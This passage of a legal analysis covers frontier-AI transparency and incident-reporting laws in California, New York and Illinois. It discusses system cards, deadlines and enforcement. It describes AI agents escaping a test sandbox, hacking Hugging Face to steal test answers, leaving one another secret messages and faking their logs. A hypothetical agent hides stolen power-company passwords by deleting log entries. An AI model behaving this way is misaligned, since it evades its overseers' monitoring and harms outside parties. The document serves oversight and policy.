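Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois, unlike California and New York, also requires the four summaries in a machine-readable format. The Illinois General Assembly said the purpose was to help people verify claims about models, but it did not define the format. A developer could argue that a PDF qualifies because software can extract its text. The stated purpose favours structured data, such as a spreadsheet with a labelled column for each value, because the labels let software match and compare values across models.

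A system card alone may not satisfy this format requirement. The Illinois act lets a card with the right information satisfy the paragraphs on the report's contents, but the format requirement is in a separate paragraph that this rule does not mention. The safest course is to publish a data file with the card. For each test, the file could give the model version, whether the safeguards were on, the number of runs, the number of successes and the threshold.

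### When the report is due

The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the model's deployment. A developer that publishes it even a few hours after release is late, since none of the laws allows a grace period.

Deployment means making the model available to a third party for use, so it can happen well before the public launch. If a company gives a model to ten banks on 1 October so that they can find flaws in their own software, and releases it to everyone on 1 November, the report is due on 1 October. The banks' access would not count as deployment if they had received the model mainly to evaluate it for the developer.

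Developers sometimes revise a report after release. On 9 September, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the alignment section of the model's card to clarify which tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the Hugging Face attack. Such corrections help readers, and a public change log makes them easy to find. But the legal duty concerns what the report contained on the day of release, so a developer should also keep the original version online.

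#### When a changed model needs a new report

A "substantially modified version" of a frontier model needs its own report. The laws do not define the phrase, but they require each large developer's framework to describe how the company decides when a change is big enough to require a new report.

On 7 October, OpenAI published a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for updated versions of two models. On 26 October, it instead covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An addendum can satisfy the law if it and the original system card together contain every required item for the new model. It should identify which results come from the old model, because readers might otherwise assume the company repeated every test.

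A developer could rerun its automated weapons and cyber tests after each update and investigate any score change larger than the usual variation. New test software alone once changed Anthropic models' virology scores by three or four points, so a ten-point rise after further training would be worth investigating.

It is less clear whether removing a safeguard requires a new report. If a company switches off its biology filter, it could argue that it has not modified the model, because the trained model is the same. But users can get more dangerous help than before. Even if no new report is due, the old one describes a protection that no longer exists, and leaving it online unchanged could amount to a misleading statement.

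### What a developer may remove

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

For example, a company might remove the name of the harmless process that stood in for making a nerve agent, but it would struggle to justify removing the success rate, and it is not allowed to remove anything just because it is embarrassing.

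The redaction rules constrain the transparency report less than they seem to, because the law requires the report to include only summaries. A developer that leaves a detail out of a summary has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to describe or justify the omission. The rules matter more for the framework, which the developer must publish in full. For the report, the ban on misleading statements protects better against selective omission.

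The laws do not specify when the five years begin. If they begin at publication, a company that published a redacted report on 1 September 2026 would have to keep the missing text until 1 September 2031. This duty covers only the redacted information, not test logs or transcripts. A developer that deletes its logs may comply with the redaction rules but struggle to show later that a published score was accurate. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to set up procedures for making redactions and keeping the originals before New York's law takes effect.

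### Two system cards against the four summaries

The table reports checks of Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, based on Mowshowitz's outline and quotations, and of OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Required summary | Fable and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | Tests for biological threats, autonomy and cyberattacks | Tests under the Preparedness Framework, and about 50 pages on alignment and monitoring |
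| Results | Below the threshold for novel weapons, with graders' scores | Critical for cyberattacks; no risk tiers from the framework written for SB 53 |
| Third-party evaluators | A report by METR on the model's capabilities | Sections on tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, an AI safety group |
| Other steps | Chapters on safeguards and on safety when the model works as an agent | Stronger protections against harmful cyber actions |

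Anthropic's card has material for all four summaries, but it is less clear how that material relates to Anthropic's SB 53 framework, which the law makes binding. The chapter with the weapons findings is titled "RSP Evaluations", after the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so a reader checking compliance has to match the findings to the framework's tiers. The section on alignment risk updates an earlier assessment, so the reader needs that document too.

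OpenAI's card does not give a risk tier for loss of control, the category in which OpenAI puts crimes by a model, although its framework promises one. The card's 50 pages on alignment and monitoring contain much of the relevant evidence, including tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and evades monitors. But without a tier, a reader cannot tell how serious OpenAI thinks the risk is.

The public can verify some of this by checking whether a card covers each required item, comparing it with the previous model's card, and testing the public version's safeguards with harmless borderline questions. Readers can also compare a company's account with what outsiders publish, such as AISI's less favourable findings on Astra.

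Readers cannot rerun the weapons tests because neither the questions nor the version of the model without safeguards is public. They also cannot find out whether the company left out other tests it ran, or whether the people who approved the release saw the same results. Expert reviewers of the documents face the same limits. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared how transparent and verifiable the cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were, but did not assess whether the models were safe.

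### Disputes since January 2026

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has made most of the public complaints under the new law, usually by comparing a company's framework with its system card.

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company said that the model had not shown that ability in indirect tests and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed, but it admitted that it had no definitive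 way to measure it.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This second criticism is stronger because it holds even if OpenAI was honest about what it originally intended. If a company can wait until release day to explain what its framework meant, it can interpret almost any promise to match what it has done. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

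On 12 February, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further evaluations had found the updated mode safe to release.

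Google published a separate card for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it released that model a week after the update. Gallagher infers that people had been using an unannounced new model for seven days. That is possible, but the scores don't prove it, because Deep Think uses more computation on each question and would score higher than the ordinary version of the same model. Google's second reply is more troubling under the state laws, because if Google ran new evaluations on a substantially modified frontier model, it owed the public a summary of them at the time of the update.

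**GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.** OpenAI's framework for SB 53, published in May, commits the company to assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a tier from one to three for each. In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra in September. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

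*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. On this view, the ratings in the system cards already summarise the assessments that matter.

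That reply works fairly well for cyberattacks, because Critical closely matches the highest cyber tier. It does not work for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, according to the Midas Project. Either OpenAI assigned a tier and left it out of the published results, which would be a reporting failure, or it did not assign one, which would be a breach of its framework. The laws prohibit both. OpenAI's best defence would be that its alignment tests amount in substance to the promised assessment, but it would still have to explain why it left out the tier.

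OpenAI again gave Preparedness ratings in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. It rated both models in the card Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Gallagher argues that Anthropic's framework for SB 53 commits the company to too little for it to violate. She writes that the framework defines risk tiers but does not attach binding safeguards to them. A framework with fewer commitments also leaves less for the transparency report to cover. Anthropic publishes far more than that minimum, but it could publish less next year without breaking the law.

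These complaints arose only because outsiders read the documents closely. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this, arguing that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Such readers are much more likely to notice a missing tier than a false score.

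### A model entry

The table shows how a large developer might write the four summaries for a model called Model X. All names and figures are invented. Both columns describe the same tests, and every statement in the right-hand column is true.

| Required summary | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | "We tested version 4, the version we released, with its safeguards off. In a laboratory trial, 400 novices attempted a harmless substitute for weapons work. Half had the model, and half had a search engine without AI. We also gave the model 300 simulated chances to steal, across 60 scenarios." | "We tested Model X extensively for catastrophic risks." |
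| Results | "With the model, 30 of 200 people succeeded, compared with 24 of 200 without it. The ratio is 1.25, with a 95% range of 0.76 to 2.06. Our threshold is 1.5, so we treat the model as having crossed it. The model never stole, which is consistent with a rate of up to 1% in these scenarios. It suspected a test in 41% of runs." | "We found no significant uplift, and the model did not steal." |
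| Third-party evaluators | "Evaluator Y tested version 4 for 15 working days with the safeguards off. We paid for the work but could not edit the findings." | "We worked with external experts." |
| Other steps | "Because of the trial result, we added a biology filter. Specialists tried to get past all our safeguards 40 times and succeeded twice. Our safety committee approved the release on 6 May by four votes to one. The dissenting member wanted a larger trial. We removed the name of the substitute task because it would show attackers which step is difficult." | "We applied appropriate safeguards and followed our framework." |

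## What must be reported to the attorney general and other state offices

Transparency reports are public and describe a model at its release. Developers must also send state offices confidential filings about later incidents and about models that only their own staff use. Each of the three states' attorneys general enforces these duties, but only the Illinois attorney general receives incident reports directly.

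| Filing | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing the report to the attorney general | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Incident that puts life at imminent risk | A suitable authority, such as the police | The same | The same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | The financial services office | Emergency management agency |
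| Disclosure statement | None | The financial services office | Emergency management agency |
| Employee reports that the act protects | Attorney general, a federal authority, or responsible people in the company | None in the act | The same as California, plus the emergency management agency |
| Yearly report by the state | Emergency office on incidents and attorney general on employee reports, from January 2027 | The financial services office, from January 2028 | Emergency management agency, by January 2029 |

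Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027, a developer may have to file four reports on a single serious incident, two of them in Illinois.

### How the attorney general lost the incident reports

Earlier versions of these laws required reports to the attorney general, so people often describe the laws that way. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required reports of safety incidents to California's attorney general within 72 hours. The July 2025 text of SB 53, which Bennett's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) examines, also sent reports to the attorney general but allowed 15 days. By the time of a later California State Assembly analysis, the bill sent them to the Office of Emergency Services instead.

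New York made a similar change. The act Hochul signed in December 2025 required reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The 2026 amendments repealed that text and gave the work to the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

There are reasonable arguments for sending incident reports to an emergency office instead of the attorney general. The findings in SB 53 describe incident reporting as a way for the government to monitor threats and respond to them, and an emergency office can do that overnight better than litigators can. A company may also write more frankly to an office that can't sue it. The drawback is that the attorney general may learn of a violation late or not at all.

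AGORA's copy of the California act still lists the attorney general among the officials who may pass incident reports on to other bodies. This looks like a remnant of the earlier draft, because nothing requires the emergency office to give the attorney general any reports, though it may do so under its power to share them with "appropriate state agencies". The New York Legislature went slightly further by requiring its office to consider forwarding reports "as appropriate", but the office can decide not to. The enforcement unit that Letitia James announced in November will depend partly on that decision.

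### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The three acts define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of these events:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
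4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign spy agency copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under any of these definitions. The part of California's SB 53 that protects employees uses a broader definition, which also covers weight theft that causes damage to or loss of property, and stolen weights are arguably lost property. But that definition only helps determine which employees are protected.

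A weight theft or loss of control must be reported if it injures even one person, and the injury need not be serious. If a frontier model running a warehouse robot ignored a command to stop and broke a worker's wrist, its developer would have to report it. The acts don't define "loss of control", however, so accidents are harder to classify. Suppose an unsupervised agent misreads a sensor and adds too much chlorine to a town's water, injuring 80 people. Its developer could argue that nobody lost control because nobody tried to stop it. An attorney general could answer that an agent that injures people against everyone's wishes is not under control. Both readings are plausible, so the developer should report the accident.

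The catastrophic-harm category may not cover attacks that kill only a few people. Suppose a model gives expert-level help with a nerve agent, and the attacker kills six people. Six deaths fall far short of the threshold for a catastrophic risk, so a developer could say that the risk did not materialise. None of the other categories would apply either, because nobody touched the weights, lost control of the model or was deceived by it. An attorney general would say that the danger did materialise but killed fewer people than it might have. The developer's reading fits the word "materialization" a little better, but a court asked to read California's act liberally might well reject it because it would leave six nerve-agent deaths unreported.

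The definition covers deception only when it is "against the frontier developer". In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 tried to trick a software maintainer, but that would not count because the maintainer was not the model's developer. Deceiving customers, victims or an outside evaluator would not count either.

### Alarming test results

An alarming test result is usually not a critical safety incident. A model can outscore every virologist on a test without harming anyone or deceiving its developer. The definition also excludes cases where a model tampers with its monitoring in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

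The state learns of such results in other ways. They may appear in the transparency report if the company releases the model, or in the confidential summaries if it uses the model internally. An employee can also report results that reveal a serious danger or a violation of the act.

The exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. If a model falsifies its logs during a chemistry test, the exclusion should not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit deception. The developer would then have to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. A fake log entry that hid an attempt to copy the model to an outside server might meet that standard, but one that hid a failed calculation probably would not.

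### Deadlines for an incident discovered on 1 March 2027

Suppose a developer in San Francisco discovers a critical safety incident at 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, and all three laws apply. The reports are due as follows:

- by 9:00 on Tuesday 2 March, to a suitable authority, if the developer also discovered at 9:00 on Monday that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury
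- by 9:00 on Thursday 4 March, to the New York office, the Illinois agency and the Illinois attorney general
- by Tuesday 16 March, to California's Office of Emergency Services

The 72 hours end at the same moment everywhere, so Thursday's deadline is 11:00 a.m. in Chicago and noon in New York. Weekends count toward the 72 hours under all of the acts. California counts in days and, under its usual rule, excludes the day of discovery.

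The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, which may be outside all three states. If an agent is interfering with a chemical plant in Ohio, the developer should call the emergency services there. The 24 hours start when the developer discovers the imminent risk, which may be days after it discovers the incident. A company would be unwise to skip the later report to California or New York because it has made an urgent call, since a call to an Ohio fire department gives neither state office the information it needs. It might argue that the call is enough because the ordinary deadline in both states is "subject to" the emergency rule.

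#### When the clock starts

Real investigations rarely have the single moment of discovery that the example assumes. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. In the State Assembly analysis, they run from the incident itself, which would be a stricter rule than the act's. In the Illinois General Assembly's act, the 72 hours start when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same trigger and adds a second, the developer's own determination that there was an incident.

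Suppose an agent is doing ordinary coding work for a developer's staff. At 9:00 on Monday, monitoring software reports that some of the agent's log entries are missing. At 15:00 on Wednesday, engineers confirm that the agent deleted them to hide that it had collected passwords for a power company's control system. The developer's safety committee meets the following Monday and concludes at 17:00 that this was a critical safety incident.

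| Event that starts the clock | New York and Illinois deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, Monday 1 March, 9:00 | Thursday 4 March, 9:00 | Tuesday 16 March |
| Engineers' findings, Wednesday 3 March, 15:00 | Saturday 6 March, 15:00 | Thursday 18 March |
| Committee's decision, Monday 8 March, 17:00 | Thursday 11 March, 17:00 | Tuesday 23 March |

In Illinois, the report is almost certainly due on Saturday 6 March. The engineers' findings would establish a reasonable belief, but the alert alone would not, because missing log entries could be a software fault. The test is what the facts support, so the company gains nothing if its managers avoid drawing a conclusion from them.

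New York's law is less clear because it joins its two triggers with "or". A developer could argue that it complies by meeting either deadline, and report on 11 March. An attorney general could argue that the earlier deadline applies, since otherwise a company could delay its report by delaying its committee's determination. The attorney general's reading makes the determination trigger almost redundant, because a company can hardly determine that an incident occurred before it has reason to believe so. But it still seems better than a reading that lets the company choose when the 72 hours start.

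The same dispute could arise in California over the word "discovering". The committee learned no new facts on 8 March, so 3 March is the more natural date of discovery. The safest course is to treat the engineers' findings as the trigger in all three states.

#### What the report says

The required report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" describing it. The states' reporting forms must also ask whether the incident involved internal use of the model. For the invented case above, a developer could write:

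| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | "26 February to 1 March 2027. We confirmed the main facts on 3 March." |
| Why it qualifies | "The agent deleted log entries to hide its actions from our monitoring. It was doing ordinary work, not a test of deception. It had collected working passwords for a power company's control system, so we believe that it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk." |
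| Description | "We stopped the agent at 9:20 on 1 March. It had not used the passwords, and the power company has replaced them. We do not yet know whether other agents did the same." |
| Internal use | "Yes." |

A developer that learns more after filing "may" submit an amended report, so amending is optional. A company could file these few lines on 6 March, discover on 20 March that 50 other agents had done the same, and leave the original report unchanged. If the other agents' conduct amounted to separate incidents, each would need its own report, but the acts contain no rule for counting them.

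The acts also don't require a developer to tell the victim. In this example, the power company would learn about the stolen passwords only if the developer or an official chose to warn it, or if another law required them to.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

By default, large developers must send the state summaries about internal use every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule by informing the emergency office in writing, while in New York the state office must agree to the new schedule. Illinois lets the developer specify the schedule but gives its agency some say over later updates.

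These summaries are the state's only regular account of a model used only inside the company, but they are slow. If a developer files on 1 April and finds a dangerous ability on 2 April, the next summary is due on 1 July, 90 days later. The duty covers "any assessment", so it does not by itself require the company to make one. That requirement comes from the framework, which must describe how the company assesses internal risk and which the company must follow. Illinois requires no framework until 2028, so the first year of summaries there could contain little.

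None of the acts specifies what a summary must contain. A useful summary would list the models in internal use that are more capable than anything the company has released, describe their access to the company's systems, and report each time one evaded monitoring. The reports of evasion would give the state a record of near misses that fall outside the four definitions.

### Disclosure statements

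A developer renews its disclosure statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owners. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%.

Each statement names three people whom the state can contact, which will be useful if an official needs an answer during an incident. The text that the Illinois Senate considered would also have the agency publish a list of the large developers that have filed, without their contact details. Outsiders have had to use estimates of computing power to guess which companies these laws cover, so the list would be an improvement.

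### Reports from employees

California's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Without waiting for an incident, these employees may report to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. They can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline.

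An engineer could therefore report that someone had copied the company's weights, or that the company had skipped a promised test, though neither is a critical safety incident. Such reports give California's attorney general information that doesn't pass through the emergency office. The section doesn't protect reports made to the emergency office. California's general whistleblower law might still protect an employee who reported there, but reporting to the attorney general is safer.

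Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report.

Illinois has similar protections and adds its emergency agency to the list of recipients. New York's act has no section on employees, so they must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The California and Illinois sections protect only employees, so a contractor who runs the company's dangerous-capability tests would need protection from another law.

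### Confidentiality and sharing between offices

Members of the public can't obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through public records requests in any of the three states. California's legislature explained that publishing the filings might endanger people or make an incident harder to handle. California also exempts employee reports. Illinois meant to exempt them too, but its exemption covers reports made under section 30, and the Senate's text puts the employee protections in section 20. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but an employee deciding whether to come forward might not want to rely on that.

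The exemptions could discourage companies from reporting more than they must. California's exemption covers a report "of a critical safety incident". If a cautious developer reported an event that turned out not to qualify, someone could argue that the report was public. Other exemptions for security information might cover it, but a company's lawyers could easily advise against reporting. The states could fix this by keeping confidential any report filed in good faith.

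New York's law allows sharing with other states more clearly than California's or Illinois's does. New York's office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include California's emergency office. California and Illinois allow sharing with their legislatures, their governors, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. In the Illinois law, "State" is capitalized and clearly means Illinois. California's wording might include another state's agency, but probably means only its own.

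Nothing requires the offices to compare the reports they receive. If a company described the same event as a serious deception in one filing and a minor software fault in another, the offices might not notice. The simplest safeguard would be a common form that goes to every office at once. Companies would probably welcome it, since they wouldn't have to write four versions of the same report during an emergency.

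### The Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of California's system. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual cyber safeguards off and no direct internet access (OpenAI, 2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. The models found a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

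Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action to 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face's systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident".

Even so, most of the definition clearly did not apply:

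| Kind of incident | Did the attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Access to model weights that results in injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The reported harm was far below the threshold |
| Loss of control that causes injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but with no reported injury |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable |

The evidence of deception comes from a report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the two groups found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board. Faking logs inside OpenAI's own systems looks very much like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring.

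OpenAI might reply that the agents were in an evaluation, but the law's exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to bring out hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore goes too far when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The company could argue that a test of unrestrained hacking also invites evasion, but then almost any deception during a cyber test would escape reporting.

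It is less clear whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk." OpenAI could point out that the agents were "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal, that the safeguards were deliberately off, and that it has since locked the prototype away. But hundreds of agents had escaped, hidden some of what they did and broken into a real company, which is strong evidence that similar agents could do worse. On balance, the attack seems to fit this definition, though a company could have concluded otherwise in good faith.

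California's officials concluded otherwise. At a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) has a transcript of the hearing. METR and Redwood published the best public evidence of deception in late August, after Snow testified. If the office reached its view without that evidence, it had good reason to reconsider.

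The timing of any report would also have been disputed. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but it let METR and Redwood examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated. So nobody outside the company can tell when the 15-day reporting period would have begun.

New York and Illinois use the same definitions, so their laws would probably have led to the same argument, but with a shorter reporting deadline. New York's original act would have made reporting more likely. Its definition also covered a model acting in ways no user had requested, the theft of a model's weights, and a critical failure of its controls. These events counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as they were evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would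 also have covered the attack.

### How California's reporting system has worked

The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* offers developers the required channel for confidentially submitting incident reports and internal-use summaries. How many submissions it has received is not publicly known. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack. Those authorities could include Cal OES, but the statement doesn't establish that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, and Snow's testimony suggests that Cal OES did not think one was due.

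The same uncertainty applies to every other incident of 2026. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. Companies may have reported some of them anyway, but the confidentiality rules would keep those reports private.

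Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said it was no secret that, when the law passed, no company had met its thresholds for an incident report. If almost nothing counts as an incident, a lack of reports could mean that companies are obeying the law or that they are ignoring it.

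California's emergency office must produce a yearly incident report "beginning January 1, 2027", which could mean that the first is due that day or only that the duty starts then. Illinois avoided this ambiguity by writing "by January 1, 2029". California's report goes to the legislature and the governor, with the information anonymised and combined. There are so few developers that even a vague description of one incident might identify the company, so the office may say very little. The attorney general's separate report on employee complaints could reveal more. A dozen complaints in a year with no reported incidents, for example, would suggest a problem with the definitions or with compliance.

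#### Should more incidents be reportable?

The emergency office says in its defence that the law does not aim to capture "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This is partly reasonable, because agents constantly break small rules during development, and an office that received a report each time would soon stop reading them. More reports would also create more documents describing security flaws, stored in more places.

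But the current reporting threshold is too high to serve the law's stated purpose, which is to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". Near misses are often the best warning of a disaster, and nearly all of them fall outside the definition. A better rule would also cover the theft of a frontier model's weights and a model's unauthorised entry into an outsider's computer system, whether or not they cause injury. This would not produce a large number of reports. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases like its own hacking incidents, it found four that it considered serious.

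OpenAI has moved towards this view. In August, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). On 18 November, the state published recommendations that include expanding incident reporting. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms. Eight days earlier, Singer and colleagues had written that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

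Only the legislature can change the definition, so the recommendations leave it as it is. Until the legislature acts, a developer whose agents break into another company may not have to report the incident to the state. The developer can still report it voluntarily, and should describe the intrusion in its next internal-use summary if the model was being used internally. Otherwise, the state may have to learn about the attack from the victim, since members of the public can also file reports.

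## Audits, investigations and penalties

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties for violating these duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York and Illinois acts all allow a suit on the four grounds in the table below. Illinois also allows one for failure to obtain its yearly audit. None of the acts sets a special standard of proof, so the attorney general should have to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred, as in most civil cases.

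### What the attorney general has to prove

In every case, the state must first show that the company is a large frontier developer. The company's accounts show its revenue, but usually only its own training records and cloud bills show how much computing power it used. In New York and Illinois, the disclosure statement should help, because a company that has filed one as a large frontier developer would find it hard to deny that status in court. California requires no such filing.

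| Violation | What the attorney general must show | Main evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or non-compliant document | The document was due, and it was absent, late or incomplete | Dated copies of the developer's website; filing records | Web archives; the state office |
| Unreported incident | The event fits the definition, the developer knew enough to start the clock, and no report arrived in time | System logs; staff messages; filing records | The developer; the victim; outside researchers; the state office |
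| False or misleading statement | The statement was materially wrong or gave a materially wrong impression | Raw test results; earlier drafts | The developer; its employees; outside evaluators |
| Breach of the framework | The framework in force contained a promise that the developer did not keep | The published framework; test schedules; committee minutes | Web archives; the developer; its employees |

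Failure to publish a required document on time is the easiest violation to prove, because the evidence is public. If a company releases a model on 3 June and its transparency report first appears on 5 June, the attorney general needs little more than two dated web pages. Failure to submit a confidential summary is harder to prove, because it is a violation only if the company had assessed the risk from internal use, and only the company's own records would show that.

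When a company doesn't report an incident, the hardest question is often whether the incident met the law's definition. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state had placed the attack on Hugging Face below SB 53's reporting threshold. That opinion doesn't bind the attorney general or a court, but OpenAI would quote it, and a judge might doubt that the company should have known better than the office that receives the reports.

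The more precisely a developer words its framework, the easier it is to prove a breach. Suppose one framework promises that "an outside evaluator will have the final model for ten working days before release", and another that "we work with outside evaluators where appropriate". An email showing that the evaluator received the model three days before release would prove a breach of the first promise, but almost nothing would prove a breach of the second.

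Some promises fall between these two, like the one OpenAI called "ambiguous" in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An attorney general could borrow the contract-law rule that courts read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. A framework isn't a contract, but the same reasoning applies because the developer chose the words and could have made them clearer.

### Honest mistakes

The ban on false and misleading statements covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk, whether in a system card, an interview or a blog post. The ban exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An analysis for the California Legislature lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

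The developer has to satisfy both halves of the exception. Suppose a transparency report says that 12% of novices succeeded at a task with the model's help, when the true figure was 31%:

| How the error happened | Good faith? | Reasonable? | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grading software had a fault that normal checks missed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tester reported the fault two weeks earlier, but the managers who wrote the report never read the message | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
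| The managers knew that the figure was wrong | No | No | No |

A party that relies on an exception in a statute usually has to prove that the exception applies, so the developer would probably need to produce records of its checks. The exception covers only statements. A company that in good faith forgets to publish a report or misreads its own framework has still broken the law, although a court could consider its good faith when setting the penalty.

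### Getting evidence from inside the company

Except when a developer fails to publish a required document, the evidence of most violations is in the developer's own files. Singer and colleagues write that the "trust but verify" approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims", but this overstates the powers in SB 53, which gives no official a right to enter a laboratory or see test logs on request.

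Attorneys general have general powers to demand documents before they sue. California's can issue subpoenas under the Government Code, and New York's can do so under the Executive Law when investigating repeated fraud or illegality. In Illinois, the main subpoena power comes from the consumer fraud act, so the attorney general may have to treat a misleading safety claim as suspected consumer deception to use it.

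An investigator also needs a reason to start looking. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that without a strong requirement for outside verification, SB 53 "risks being enforced only in fairly egregious cases". Employees are the most promising source of leads, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection. An accountant at an AI company falls outside the special protections because managing safety incidents isn't part of the job. California's general whistleblower law still protects the accountant for reporting a violation to the government, but it offers less protection for reporting a serious danger that breaks no rule.

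### Illinois's yearly audit

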